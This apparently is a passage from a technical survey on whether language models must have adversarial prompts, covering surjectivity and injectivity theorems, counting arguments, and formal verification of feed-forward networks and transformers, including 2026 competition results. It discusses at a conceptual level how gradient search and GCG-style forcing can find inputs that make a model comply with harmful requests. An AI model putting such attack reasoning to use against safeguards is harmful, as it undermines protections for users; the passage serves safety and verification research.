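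A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that GPT-style transformers are surjective as functions from sequences of vectors to sequences of vectors. The result holds for almost all parameter settings, so ordinary training methods are unlikely to avoid it.

The proof uses a feature of nearly all modern transformers. Each layer normalises its input x, which puts the vector within fixed limits, then applies a function f and adds the original input back:

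g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x,

where LN is the normalisation. Because LN(x) stays within fixed limits and f is continuous, the term f(LN(x)) cannot exceed some maximum size, however large x is. To reach a chosen output y, one needs an x for which

x = y − f(LN(x)).

The right-hand side always lies within a fixed distance of y, so it maps a large enough ball of vectors into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the required x. A stack of layers can reach every output if each layer can.

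For example, suppose g takes and returns single numbers, and the bounded term always lies between −3 and 3. Then g(y − 4) is below y and g(y + 4) is above y. Since g is continuous, it must equal y at some input between y − 4 and y + 4.

Jiang and Haghtalab tested this on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from newspaper articles published in 2025, long after the model was trained, and 25 sequences of random words. They used gradient descent to find input vectors for all 45, which took about ten seconds per token. They infer that a model's ability to output a protected sentence is weak evidence that it memorised the sentence, at least when the inputs are unusual.

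As with the adversarial pictures, the embeddings that make the model comply may not correspond to any text. Suppose a model takes one number as input and outputs another, refusing if the output is positive and complying if it is negative. Let f always equal 100, so that g(x) = x + 100. Then g can output any number, including negative ones. But if every token's embedding lies between −1 and 1, every token gives an output between 99 and 101, so the model always refuses. An attacker would need an input below −100 to make it comply, and no token provides one. A model that always refuses is compatible with the theorem because the theorem's conclusion is about embeddings, not text.

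Even an attacker who can choose any final vector b may be unable to make the model output a particular token. Greedy decoding picks the token whose vector has the largest dot product with b. If three tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 1, 2 and 3, then a positive b selects the token at 3 and a negative b selects the token at 1. No value of b gives the token at 2 a larger dot product than both of the others. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore limit their claim to tokens whose vectors satisfy a separation condition.

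Text generation adds a further restriction, because the model's own output becomes part of its next input. In the GPT-2 experiment, the researchers chose the input at every position, which a user cannot do while the model is replying. They also prove that surjectivity fails once the model feeds its output back. Each layer adds only a bounded amount to its input, so the whole network moves a vector by at most some distance C. If the first output vector b₁ is the next input, the second output b₂ must lie within C of b₁, so the model cannot produce every pair of outputs. A real language model feeds back the embedding of the chosen token instead of b₁ itself, so this result does not describe ordinary text generation exactly either.

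The theorem applies better to attackers who control continuous inputs, such as the images that Carlini and colleagues used, although an image encoder cannot produce every possible embedding. Jiang and Haghtalab prove a similar result for a type of robot controller, showing that almost any sequence of actions has some sequence of observations that leads to it.

### Counting prompts and outputs

For text, a simple count rules out surjectivity between prompts and longer outputs. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vⁿ prompts of n tokens. Under greedy decoding each prompt produces one output, so together they produce at most Vⁿ different outputs. But there are Vᵐ texts of m tokens, and if m is larger than n, at least Vᵐ − Vⁿ of them cannot come from any prompt of n tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and prompts of 20 tokens, the limits are:

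| Output length | Largest fraction of texts that the prompts can produce |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens | all |
| 21 tokens | 1 in 50,257 |
| 22 tokens | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| 25 tokens | 1 in 3 × 10²³ |
| 40 tokens | 1 in 10⁹⁴ |

Allowing shorter prompts as well barely changes these limits, because all prompts of fewer than 20 tokens together add only 0.002% to the total.

The argument also works for random decoding if a text counts as reachable only when its probability exceeds a threshold ε. Each prompt can then reach fewer than 1/ε texts, because the probabilities cannot add up to more than one. With a threshold of 1%, that is fewer than 100 texts per prompt, so 20-token prompts can still reach at most about one in 500 of the 21-token texts.

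The counting argument shows that short prompts cannot make a model output every possible text, but it does not show that the model is safe. Nearly all long token strings are gibberish, so the texts that short prompts cannot produce could all be gibberish, and those they can produce could include every harmful text that anyone would want. An attacker also needs only one harmful output. Jiang and Haghtalab note that a model that is not surjective may still produce every harmful behaviour.

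The limit also does not apply when the prompt is longer than the output. For example, if a model repeats any text on request, a short instruction followed by the text will produce that text. Jiang and Haghtalab consider such attacks a moderate risk for language models, because the attacker must already know the harmful text. They add that an attacker can learn something new by forcing only a known opening and letting the model write the rest, as GCG does.

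### Different prompts, different internal states

A related theorem can seem to bear on the question. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different vectors at a transformer's last token. The model computes its next-token probabilities from this vector. A function is injective if no two inputs share an output.

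In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two given prompts' states as a function of the model's parameters. For transformers with smooth components, this function is either zero for all parameter settings or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by showing how to construct a setting that gives the two prompts different states. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore have zero probability of giving two prompts the same state. They also prove that this remains true after a finite number of gradient descent steps. The guarantee can fail if someone gives two tokens identical embeddings or quantises the model (rounds its numbers to save memory). In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

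Harm depends on which outputs occur, and injectivity does not restrict which ones do. The function g(x) = x + 100 is injective, meaning that different inputs give different outputs, but the model in the earlier example refuses for every token. In a language model, many states lead to the same next token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V² two-token prompts but only V possible next tokens, so under greedy decoding many prompts must produce the same next token.

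The word "invertible" in the paper's title refers to recovering a prompt from the states it produced. The recovery program goes through the positions in order, trying tokens from the vocabulary at each one until a token reproduces the state recorded there. This works because some token did produce that state. If an attacker instead starts from a state that would lead to harmful output, there may be no matching token, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

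### Some models or every useful model

The searches of 2023 proved that some language models have adversarial prompts. The claim that every useful model has them is much stronger, and whether it is true depends on what "useful" means. For example, a bank could run a helpline on a model that either chooses one of 500 approved answers or says that it cannot help. This model would be useful to customers, and it would have no adversarial prompts if none of the approved answers were harmful.

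A proof about general-purpose assistants needs a stronger definition of usefulness that does not assume the conclusion. Requiring a useful model to repeat any text on request does assume it, because some of that text is harmful. If the model only has to repeat harmless text, the repetition argument no longer shows that it will produce anything harmful. The conclusion does follow when the specification contradicts itself. For example, a specification might require the warning about bleach and vinegar in answer to a safety question but prohibit the same sentence in any output. The safety question is then an adversarial prompt for every model that gives the required answer.

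Wolf et al. and Su et al. make assumptions about what a model retains after training, so they don't need to define usefulness. Their results apply to every model that meets the assumptions, and whether a given model does is an empirical question. Ball et al. prove only that some models defeat every fast filter. None of these results shows that every general-purpose assistant must have an adversarial prompt, or that a developer could build one that has none.

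### Prompts that exist but cannot be found

An adversarial prompt may exist but be practically impossible to find. Suppose a developer protects a model with a random 256-bit password and stores only the result of applying a one-way function to it. Such a function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The model complies with a harmful request only if the prompt contains a string that the function maps to the stored result. An adversarial prompt exists, because the password would work. But if guessing is the best available method, an attacker without the password needs more than 10⁷⁶ attempts on average.

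The existence proofs differ in how much they help an attacker. Wolf and colleagues describe how to write the prompt, and their experiment shows that a rough approximation of the bad component can be enough to do so. They also prove, under an additional assumption, that most prompts drawn from that component work if they are long enough. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the attacker can produce the prompts about as quickly as harmless ones. Jiang and Haghtalab's fixed-point argument shows only that a suitable input exists. To find examples, they had to use gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to succeed.

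Jiang and Haghtalab caution against relying on the difficulty of finding adversarial prompts to keep a model safe. Finding an input for the hardest target may be infeasible, but an attacker only needs to succeed on some harmful requests and may have a great deal of computing power.

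## How absence is proved for feed-forward networks

For some networks, a program can prove that no input in a stated set produces an excluded output, even if the set contains infinitely many inputs. Most of them are feed-forward networks, which take a fixed list of numbers and pass it through a series of layers. Each node in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and then usually applies the function

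ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A much-studied example is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. Earlier certification work included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that such tests cannot prove a network never gives wrong advice, because the possible inputs are continuous. They set out to prove, for instance, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead.

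### What a verifier receives and returns

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It takes the network, the perturbation set and a condition on the output. For an image classifier, the condition is usually that the correct class keeps the highest score. If m(x) is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, the verifier has to prove that m(x) > 0 for every x in the set. It usually does this by computing a lower bound on m, as *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) explains. For example, showing that m never falls below 0.3 proves the condition without finding the exact minimum.

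The verifier returns a proof that the condition holds, a counterexample, or "unknown". It is sound if it never certifies a false statement. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, because one that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the condition or finds a counterexample.

SobolBox, an unsound tool in a 2026 verification competition, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that the condition holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound". In one set of 21 problems, the two best tools found counterexamples for 12. SobolBox found them for 10 and received penalties on two other problems, probably because it had reported that false conditions held.

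### A worked example

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

At most one of the two terms is positive, so y is the absolute value of x and lies between 0 and 1. The verifier has to prove that y is always below 1.5.

Bound propagation computes limits for each layer from the limits of the layer before. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic, which stores a lowest and a highest value for each node. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y is below 1.5. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, but interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it treats the two nodes as independent.

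If the verifier reported a violation here, it would be a false alarm. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the general pattern. The computed limits contain every output the network can produce, so if all values within the limits meet the condition, the network does too. But the limits may also contain values the network cannot produce, so finding a value within them that violates the condition does not prove that the network can violate it. In that case, a careful verifier returns "unknown" unless it has an actual input whose output violates the condition.

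Splitting the input range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is at most 0, so ReLU(−x) is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every allowed input, so y is always below 1.5.

Linear relaxation proves the same claim without splitting. Instead of a fixed limit, it gives each ReLU an upper and a lower limit that are straight-line functions of the ReLU's input. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, the line that joins its values at the two ends. Therefore

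y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The terms in x cancel because the verifier tracks that both nodes depend on the same input. The 2018 method CROWN carries such linear limits through all the layers of a network. The lower limit can be any line az with a between 0 and 1, and the best slope a depends on the rest of the network. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradients to choose these slopes.

Linear relaxation can still be too loose. The output 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) is zero for every x, but the best upper limit from linear relaxation for x between −1 and 1 is 1, because at x = 0 the relaxation allows ReLU(x) to be 0.5 while ReLU(2x) is 0. Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes this, because the output is 2x − 2x when x is positive and 0 − 0 when x is negative. Interval arithmetic would still be too loose after the split, giving limits of −2 and 2 for x between 0 and 1.

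Branch and bound combines splitting with bound propagation. The verifier first computes limits for the whole perturbation set. If these are inconclusive, it splits the set and computes limits for each part, and these limits are usually tighter. It sets aside the parts where it has proved the condition and keeps splitting the others until none are left or it finds a counterexample. It can split the range of an input or split by whether a particular ReLU receives a positive or negative number. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

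### Why exact verification is possible but hard

A ReLU is either active, when its output equals its input, or inactive, when its output is zero. If the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function. Linear programming can then efficiently decide whether any input that produces those states violates a linear condition. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of states, so piecewise linearity reduces a question about infinitely many inputs to a finite number of linear programs. Softmax, the function that attention uses to turn scores into weights, has no such linear pieces.

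Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into it. Here the solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. Nobody knows a method that quickly solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

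Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows the difficulty. In the problem 3-SAT, the task is to set each variable to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or c", is true. The expression ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if all three variables are 0, and 0 if at least one is 1. For "not a", 1 − a replaces a. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive for anything between, so it detects inputs that are neither true nor false. A network that adds up all these expressions can output 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can be 0 would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and 3-SAT is NP-complete.

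NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many networks are much easier to check. If the limits show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, the ReLU's state is fixed and it needs no split. One split can also tighten the limits on many other nodes. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10% of the ReLUs, the new limits fixed all the rest.

Their program, Reluplex, also delays splitting. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may try every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Reluplex instead gives every node a provisional value and repairs inconsistencies one at a time, splitting a ReLU only after repairing it five times. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that this procedure is a form of branch and bound.

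Katz and colleagues illustrate the repairs with the two-ReLU network above. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. This requires ReLU(x) to be 0.5, which requires x to be 0.5. ReLU(−x) is then 0 and all the constraints hold, so Reluplex has found such an input without a split.

Reluplex proved that none of the 42 ACAS Xu networks tested ever outputs "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. Proving a harder property, about a distant and slower aircraft, took an average of 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits per network for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four others. It also found violations of another property in 35 networks, but that behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the specification was at fault.

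Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, including five on which Reluplex had run out of time. Part of the gain comes from better hardware, since all three ran on graphics processors. Four tools also solved all 100 problems in a set built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, even though that many variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false values.

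### Results of the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on computers of equal cost, and each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026, the main track had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in total.

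| Tool | Conditions proved | Counterexamples found | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear relaxation with branch and bound. Vibecheck uses similar techniques, and its developers at Stony Brook University had the AI system Claude write it over two months.

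SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples with gradients and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but completed only about a quarter as many proofs. Splitting therefore seems to matter much more for proving that no counterexample exists than for finding one. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because SuperSimple had no graphics processor and the designers of several sets had removed problems that plain CROWN could solve.

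The 94% is the share of problems decided either way, and more than a third of those were decided by a counterexample. The figure is also raised by one set, safeNLP, which supplied 1,080 of the problems and used networks with only about 4,000 parameters. Without that set, α,β-CROWN solved 91%. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed several of the other sets. The results for individual sets are more informative than the total.

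| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (safety of control systems) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
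| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. α,β-CROWN proved every condition for VGGNet16, the largest network, but some of those conditions allowed only one pixel to change. It left 77 problems undecided on two transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters.

SafeNLP comes closest to language models. A language model first turns each sentence into an embedding, and a small network then classifies the embedding, for example to recognise whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting embeddings. The verifier has to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. A counterexample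 may be a point that no sentence produces, and a proof covers only rewordings whose embeddings fall inside the box. Both results apply only to the small network, not to the language model that produces the embeddings.

### Mistakes in verifiers

A program that implements a sound method can still make mistakes. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding removes the guarantee of soundness. In the 2026 competition, eight tools received penalties for wrong answers or for counterexamples that were missing or invalid. Agate received 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94, and α,β-CROWN received one.

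When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the claimed counterexample. If the output violates the condition, the other tool's proof was wrong. But a wrong proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. One set of problems, SoundnessBench, therefore contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Carlini and colleagues similarly built cases with known solutions to test search programs. Eight of NeuralSAT's penalties came from SoundnessBench.

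The ViT set has no such protection, because its designers removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples. A tool that wrongly certified everything in it would probably escape a penalty. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool reported more than 111. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it received penalties on two other sets, so its result needs independent confirmation. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that can be checked separately, as counterexamples already can.

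### A region around one input

Most of these proofs cover only a small region around one input. For a photograph, a typical proof shows that the classification stays the same as long as no colour value changes by more than 2/255 of its range. The verifier has to start again for each new photograph.

Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which a verifier has proved that the network gives the correct label throughout the region. One network in the 2026 competition correctly classifies 83.54% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With up to 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct throughout the region for 66.04% of the test pictures and ran out of time on 6.58%. Certified accuracy is only an estimate for new pictures of the same kind, because the proofs cover only the regions around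 the tested pictures. These regions are a tiny part of the possible inputs. Each contains less than one part in 10⁵⁵⁰⁰ of all possible CIFAR-10 pictures, because a picture has 3,072 colour values and the region covers at most 4/255 of the range of each.

A global property covers every input the network can receive. The cersyve set comes close, since the verifier must prove that a control system stays safe when it starts from any state within fixed limits. The ACAS Xu properties lie in between because they cover large regions, such as all encounters with a distant and much slower aircraft, but not every encounter.

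Proofs over large regions are feasible for the ACAS Xu networks partly because they have only five inputs. Cutting the range of each input in half gives 32 parts, but doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a small picture gives about 10⁹²⁵. Splitting on whether each ReLU is active or inactive avoids this growth, but a larger region leaves more ReLUs that can be either, so there are more cases to check.

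A global property also needs a rule that gives the right output for every input. Engineers can write such a rule for aircraft, but nobody can write one that identifies every picture of a cat, so verifiers of image classifiers start from pictures that people have already labelled. A ban on the word "purple" in a language model's replies avoids this problem because the same rule applies to every prompt. Proving that the word never appears in replies to prompts in the region around one prompt would not rule it out for prompts outside that region.

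## Why attention makes verification harder

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN often failed to reach a verdict on the small vision transformers. These models contain attention, an operation for which ordinary bound propagation gives loose bounds.

### What attention computes

An attention head lets each token collect information from other tokens. It multiplies every token's vector by three fixed matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head compares that position's query q with the key kⱼ of each token j and computes a score:

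sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d.

Here d is the number of coordinates in a query, which is 64 in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values, a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ.

A feed-forward ReLU network multiplies each incoming value by a number fixed during training. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, first a query by a key and then an attention weight by a value. Changing one word can therefore change both factors.

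Softmax also makes each token's weight depend on the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0 and 2 and values of 10 and 20. Their weights are 12% and 88%, so the output is 18.8. If the first score rises to 2, the weights become equal and the output falls to 15, although the second token's score and value have not changed.

Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result. Changing one input coordinate therefore changes every output coordinate, and a verifier has to bound the result of dividing by a quantity that depends on the whole vector.

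A verifier can reduce a ReLU network to a finite number of linear cases by fixing which ReLUs are active, but a transformer still contains products and exponentials after this step. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) finds the exact smallest change to an input that alters a transformer's prediction, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point out that the method applies to sparsemax, a piecewise-linear substitute for softmax, and not to standard attention.

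### Bounding a product with a plane

Linear relaxation needs a linear upper limit for each product. Let q and k now be single coordinates of a query and a key, both between −1 and 1. One valid limit is the plane

qk ≤ q − k + 1.

The plane exceeds the product by (1 + q)(1 − k), which is never negative in this range. The plane is exact when q = −1 or k = 1. It overshoots by 1 at the centre, where q and k are both 0, and by 4 at q = 1 and k = −1.

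No other plane gives a tighter upper bound at the centre. The product equals 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so any plane that bounds it from above must be at least 1 at both corners, and therefore at the centre, which is halfway between them.

An attention score in GPT-2 small adds 64 such products and divides the sum by 8. At the centre the true score is 0, but the planes allow 8. Softmax exponentiates the score, so this error becomes a factor of e⁸, or about 2,981.

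A score of 8 requires all 64 coordinates to reach their extremes together, which they usually cannot do. Suppose the query and the keys are vectors of length at most 1. Any one coordinate can still reach −1 or 1, but the dot product must lie between −1 and 1, so the true score stays between −1/8 and 1/8. If the head attends to two tokens, each gets between 44% and 56% of the weight. A verifier that bounds the 64 products separately cannot prove limits tighter than −8 and 8, which allow a token to get almost none of the weight or almost all of it.

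The error is much smaller for small regions. If each coordinate can move by at most ±0.1, the plane overshoots by 0.1² = 0.01 at the centre. The score is then too high by 0.08, and its exponential by about 8%. But the error grows with the square of the width, and each layer starts from the loosened limits of the layer before, so limits that are nearly exact after one layer can be useless after several.

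### Verifiers from 2020 to 2023

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented what they believe was the first verifier for transformers. Their main example is a model that classifies a text as positive or negative. The verifier has to prove that the classification does not change when the embeddings of chosen words move by up to a set distance and the other words stay fixed.

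Shi and colleagues extended CROWN, the linear-relaxation method for feed-forward networks, by adding planes that bound the product qk, such as q − k + 1. A simple formula gives the plane for any range of q and k. An earlier method for recurrent networks found its planes by gradient descent, which would be too slow for the many products in attention. To bound a division x/y, Shi and colleagues first bounded 1/y and then bounded the product of x and 1/y.

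CROWN traces each bound backwards through the network to the input. In attention, every output depends on every position, so this takes a lot of computation for long texts. Shi and colleagues instead compute the bounds for attention forwards and use the slower but tighter backward method for the other layers. This reduces the computation in the backward part by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Their bounds were much tighter than those from interval arithmetic.

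A 2021 method by Bonaert and others uses zonotopes, which record how values depend on each other. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms that lie between −1 and 1. For example, if one value is 3 + n and another is 5 − n, their sum is always 8, which the verifier could not work out from a separate interval for each value. *Are Transformers More Robust?* credits the method with better speed and precision, partly because it reduces the number of noise terms and uses the fact that softmax weights add up to 1.

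In 2023, Wei and others bounded softmax as a single operation, with a convex function below it and a concave function above. These curved bounds can follow softmax more closely than linear bounds can, and they still work with efficient optimisation methods.

### Solving the softmax step exactly

An example shows the remaining error in the softmax step. Suppose three tokens have values of 0, 3 and 6, and each score can be anything from 0 to 0.69, so that its exponential lies between 1 and 2. The verifier has to find the lowest possible output. Each weight lies between 0.2 and 0.5, so treating the weights independently gives a lower bound of 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.8. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 raises the bound to 2.1, which is still below the true minimum of 2.25.

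In 2026, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi published Vertex-Softmax, a fast way to find this minimum exactly. If the other scores stay fixed, raising one score always moves the output towards that token's value or leaves it unchanged. The minimum therefore occurs with every score at one end of its range. They prove that the tokens with the lowest values should have their highest scores, and the remaining tokens their lowest. The method therefore only has to sort the tokens by value and try each cut-off.

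| Tokens at their highest score | Exponentials | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| First | 2, 1, 1 | 2.25 |
| First two | 2, 2, 1 | 2.4 |
| All | 2, 2, 2 | 3 |

For n tokens, a verifier needs to try only n + 1 cut-offs instead of 2ⁿ combinations of highest and lowest scores. This gives the tightest bound it can prove if it knows only the values and the separate ranges of the scores.

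Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on artificial attention heads, with 600 trials for each number of tokens. They compared it with convex softmax bounds of the 2023 type and ran attacks to find inputs with a low margin. A positive margin means that the required condition holds. The last two columns below give averages.

| Tokens | Certified, convex bounds | Certified, exact softmax | Lowest margin found by attack | Lower bound proved with exact softmax |
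|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 18.0% | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 0.16 | −0.34 |
| 16 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.09 | −0.43 |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | 0.07 | −0.47 |
| 128 | 0% | 0% | 0.01 | −0.53 |

The certified rate fell from 18.0% at 4 tokens to zero at 32, even though the softmax step was exact throughout. Looser bounds explain only part of this fall, because the longer heads were also closer to violating the condition. Between 4 and 32 tokens, the lowest margin that attacks found dropped by 0.19, while the average proved bound dropped by 0.26. But the gap between the two was already 0.46 at 4 tokens, more than the margin that the verifier had to prove.

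The exact solver helped more on small image classifiers. For a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and divides each picture into 49 patches, the solver raised the share of correctly classified pictures with a certificate from 46.5% to 92.5%. For a model that classifies all ten digits and uses 16 patches, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2% with the same allowed change to the pixels.

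### Choosing better planes

BuFFeT, a 2026 program by Liu and colleagues, improved the treatment of products. The plane q − k + 1 has a mirror image, k − q + 1, which is also a valid upper limit. The second plane is exact at q = 1 and k = −1, where the first is worst. Taking the lower of the two at every point would give a tighter limit, but it would have a crease where the planes meet, and the number of flat pieces would multiply from layer to layer.

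BuFFeT keeps a single plane by mixing the two:

(1 − α)(q − k + 1) + α(k − q + 1),

with α between 0 and 1. The method of Shi and colleagues corresponds to α = 0. A fast version of BuFFeT picks either 0 or 1 for each product, based on the ranges of q and k. A slower version adjusts all the α values by gradient descent until it has a proof or runs out of steps. Every mixture still equals 1 at the centre, so the program can only choose how the plane tilts.

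Liu and colleagues tested ten models that classify film or business reviews as positive or negative. Eight have between one and six layers, and the other two are versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. For each of 1,400 tasks, the researchers measured how far the embedding of a single word could move before the verifier could no longer prove that the classification would stay the same.

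With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the 2020 method. With six layers, its fast version certified distances up to 1.8 times as large as the 2020 method did, and its slow version up to 3.6 times as large. For TinyBERT, the distances were up to about 2.7 times as large. The fast version sometimes did worse than the 2020 method. The larger gains in deeper models are consistent with errors building up from layer to layer.

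| Film-review model | 2020 method | BuFFeT, fast | BuFFeT, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 6 layers | 11 s | 13 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

All these proofs cover regions of embedding space, and most points in those regions match no word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word may contain few meaningful alternatives, so even a certified distance 3.6 times as large may not reach any synonym.

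### Softmax or the query-key product

Researchers disagree about which part of attention causes the difficulty. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi write that transformers are harder to verify than feed-forward networks and that "softmax attention is the reason". Liu and colleagues focus on the products in attention. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that softmax is well behaved and that the difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by a varying key.

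Ataei argues in part that softmax cannot amplify errors without limit. If no score changes by more than some amount, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most that amount, however many tokens there are. If the scores can vary independently within known ranges, the exact worst case is quick to compute, as Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved.

Ataei proves that, with the query-key product, finding the exact worst case for one head is NP-hard even for two tokens, one of which supplies the query, when every coordinate can vary within its own range. The proof uses the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a set of points joined by lines into two groups so that as many lines as possible run from one group to the other.

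A simplified version of the construction shows how a score can encode this problem. Give the key one coordinate for each point and the query one coordinate for each line, all between −1 and 1. For a line between points i and j, add the term

u(kᵢ − kⱼ)

to the score, where u is the query coordinate for that line. If kᵢ and kⱼ are 1 and −1, the points are in different groups and the term can reach 2. If they are equal, the term is 0. The highest possible score is therefore twice the largest number of lines that any division can cut. For a triangle, at most two of the three lines can run between the groups, so the highest score is 4. The head's output rises with the score, so a verifier that could always find the exact maximum output quickly would also solve the maximum cut problem quickly.

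Approximate answers can be hard to compute too. Suppose the score can vary over an interval whose length is between 1.12 and 2 units. Ataei proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always give an upper bound within 1/200 of the range of possible outputs. This result concerns the worst cases, so a fast method may still do well on many heads.

One practical reason transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks is that softmax remains curved however finely a verifier splits the range of a score, while splitting a ReLU network eventually leaves only linear cases. NP-hardness alone does not explain the difference, because exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete.

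The two papers also measure different things. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi show that existing verifiers lost a lot of precision at the softmax step, since replacing only that step doubled the certified share on the two-digit task. Ataei shows which part remains hard for every possible method. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's diagnosis suggests that softmax is not the main remaining obstacle. In a small test with one row of attention, the bound was still 0.205 too low after they solved the softmax step exactly. Loose limits on the values caused 0.157 of this, and treating the scores as independent caused the rest.

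### Exact answers for lists of words

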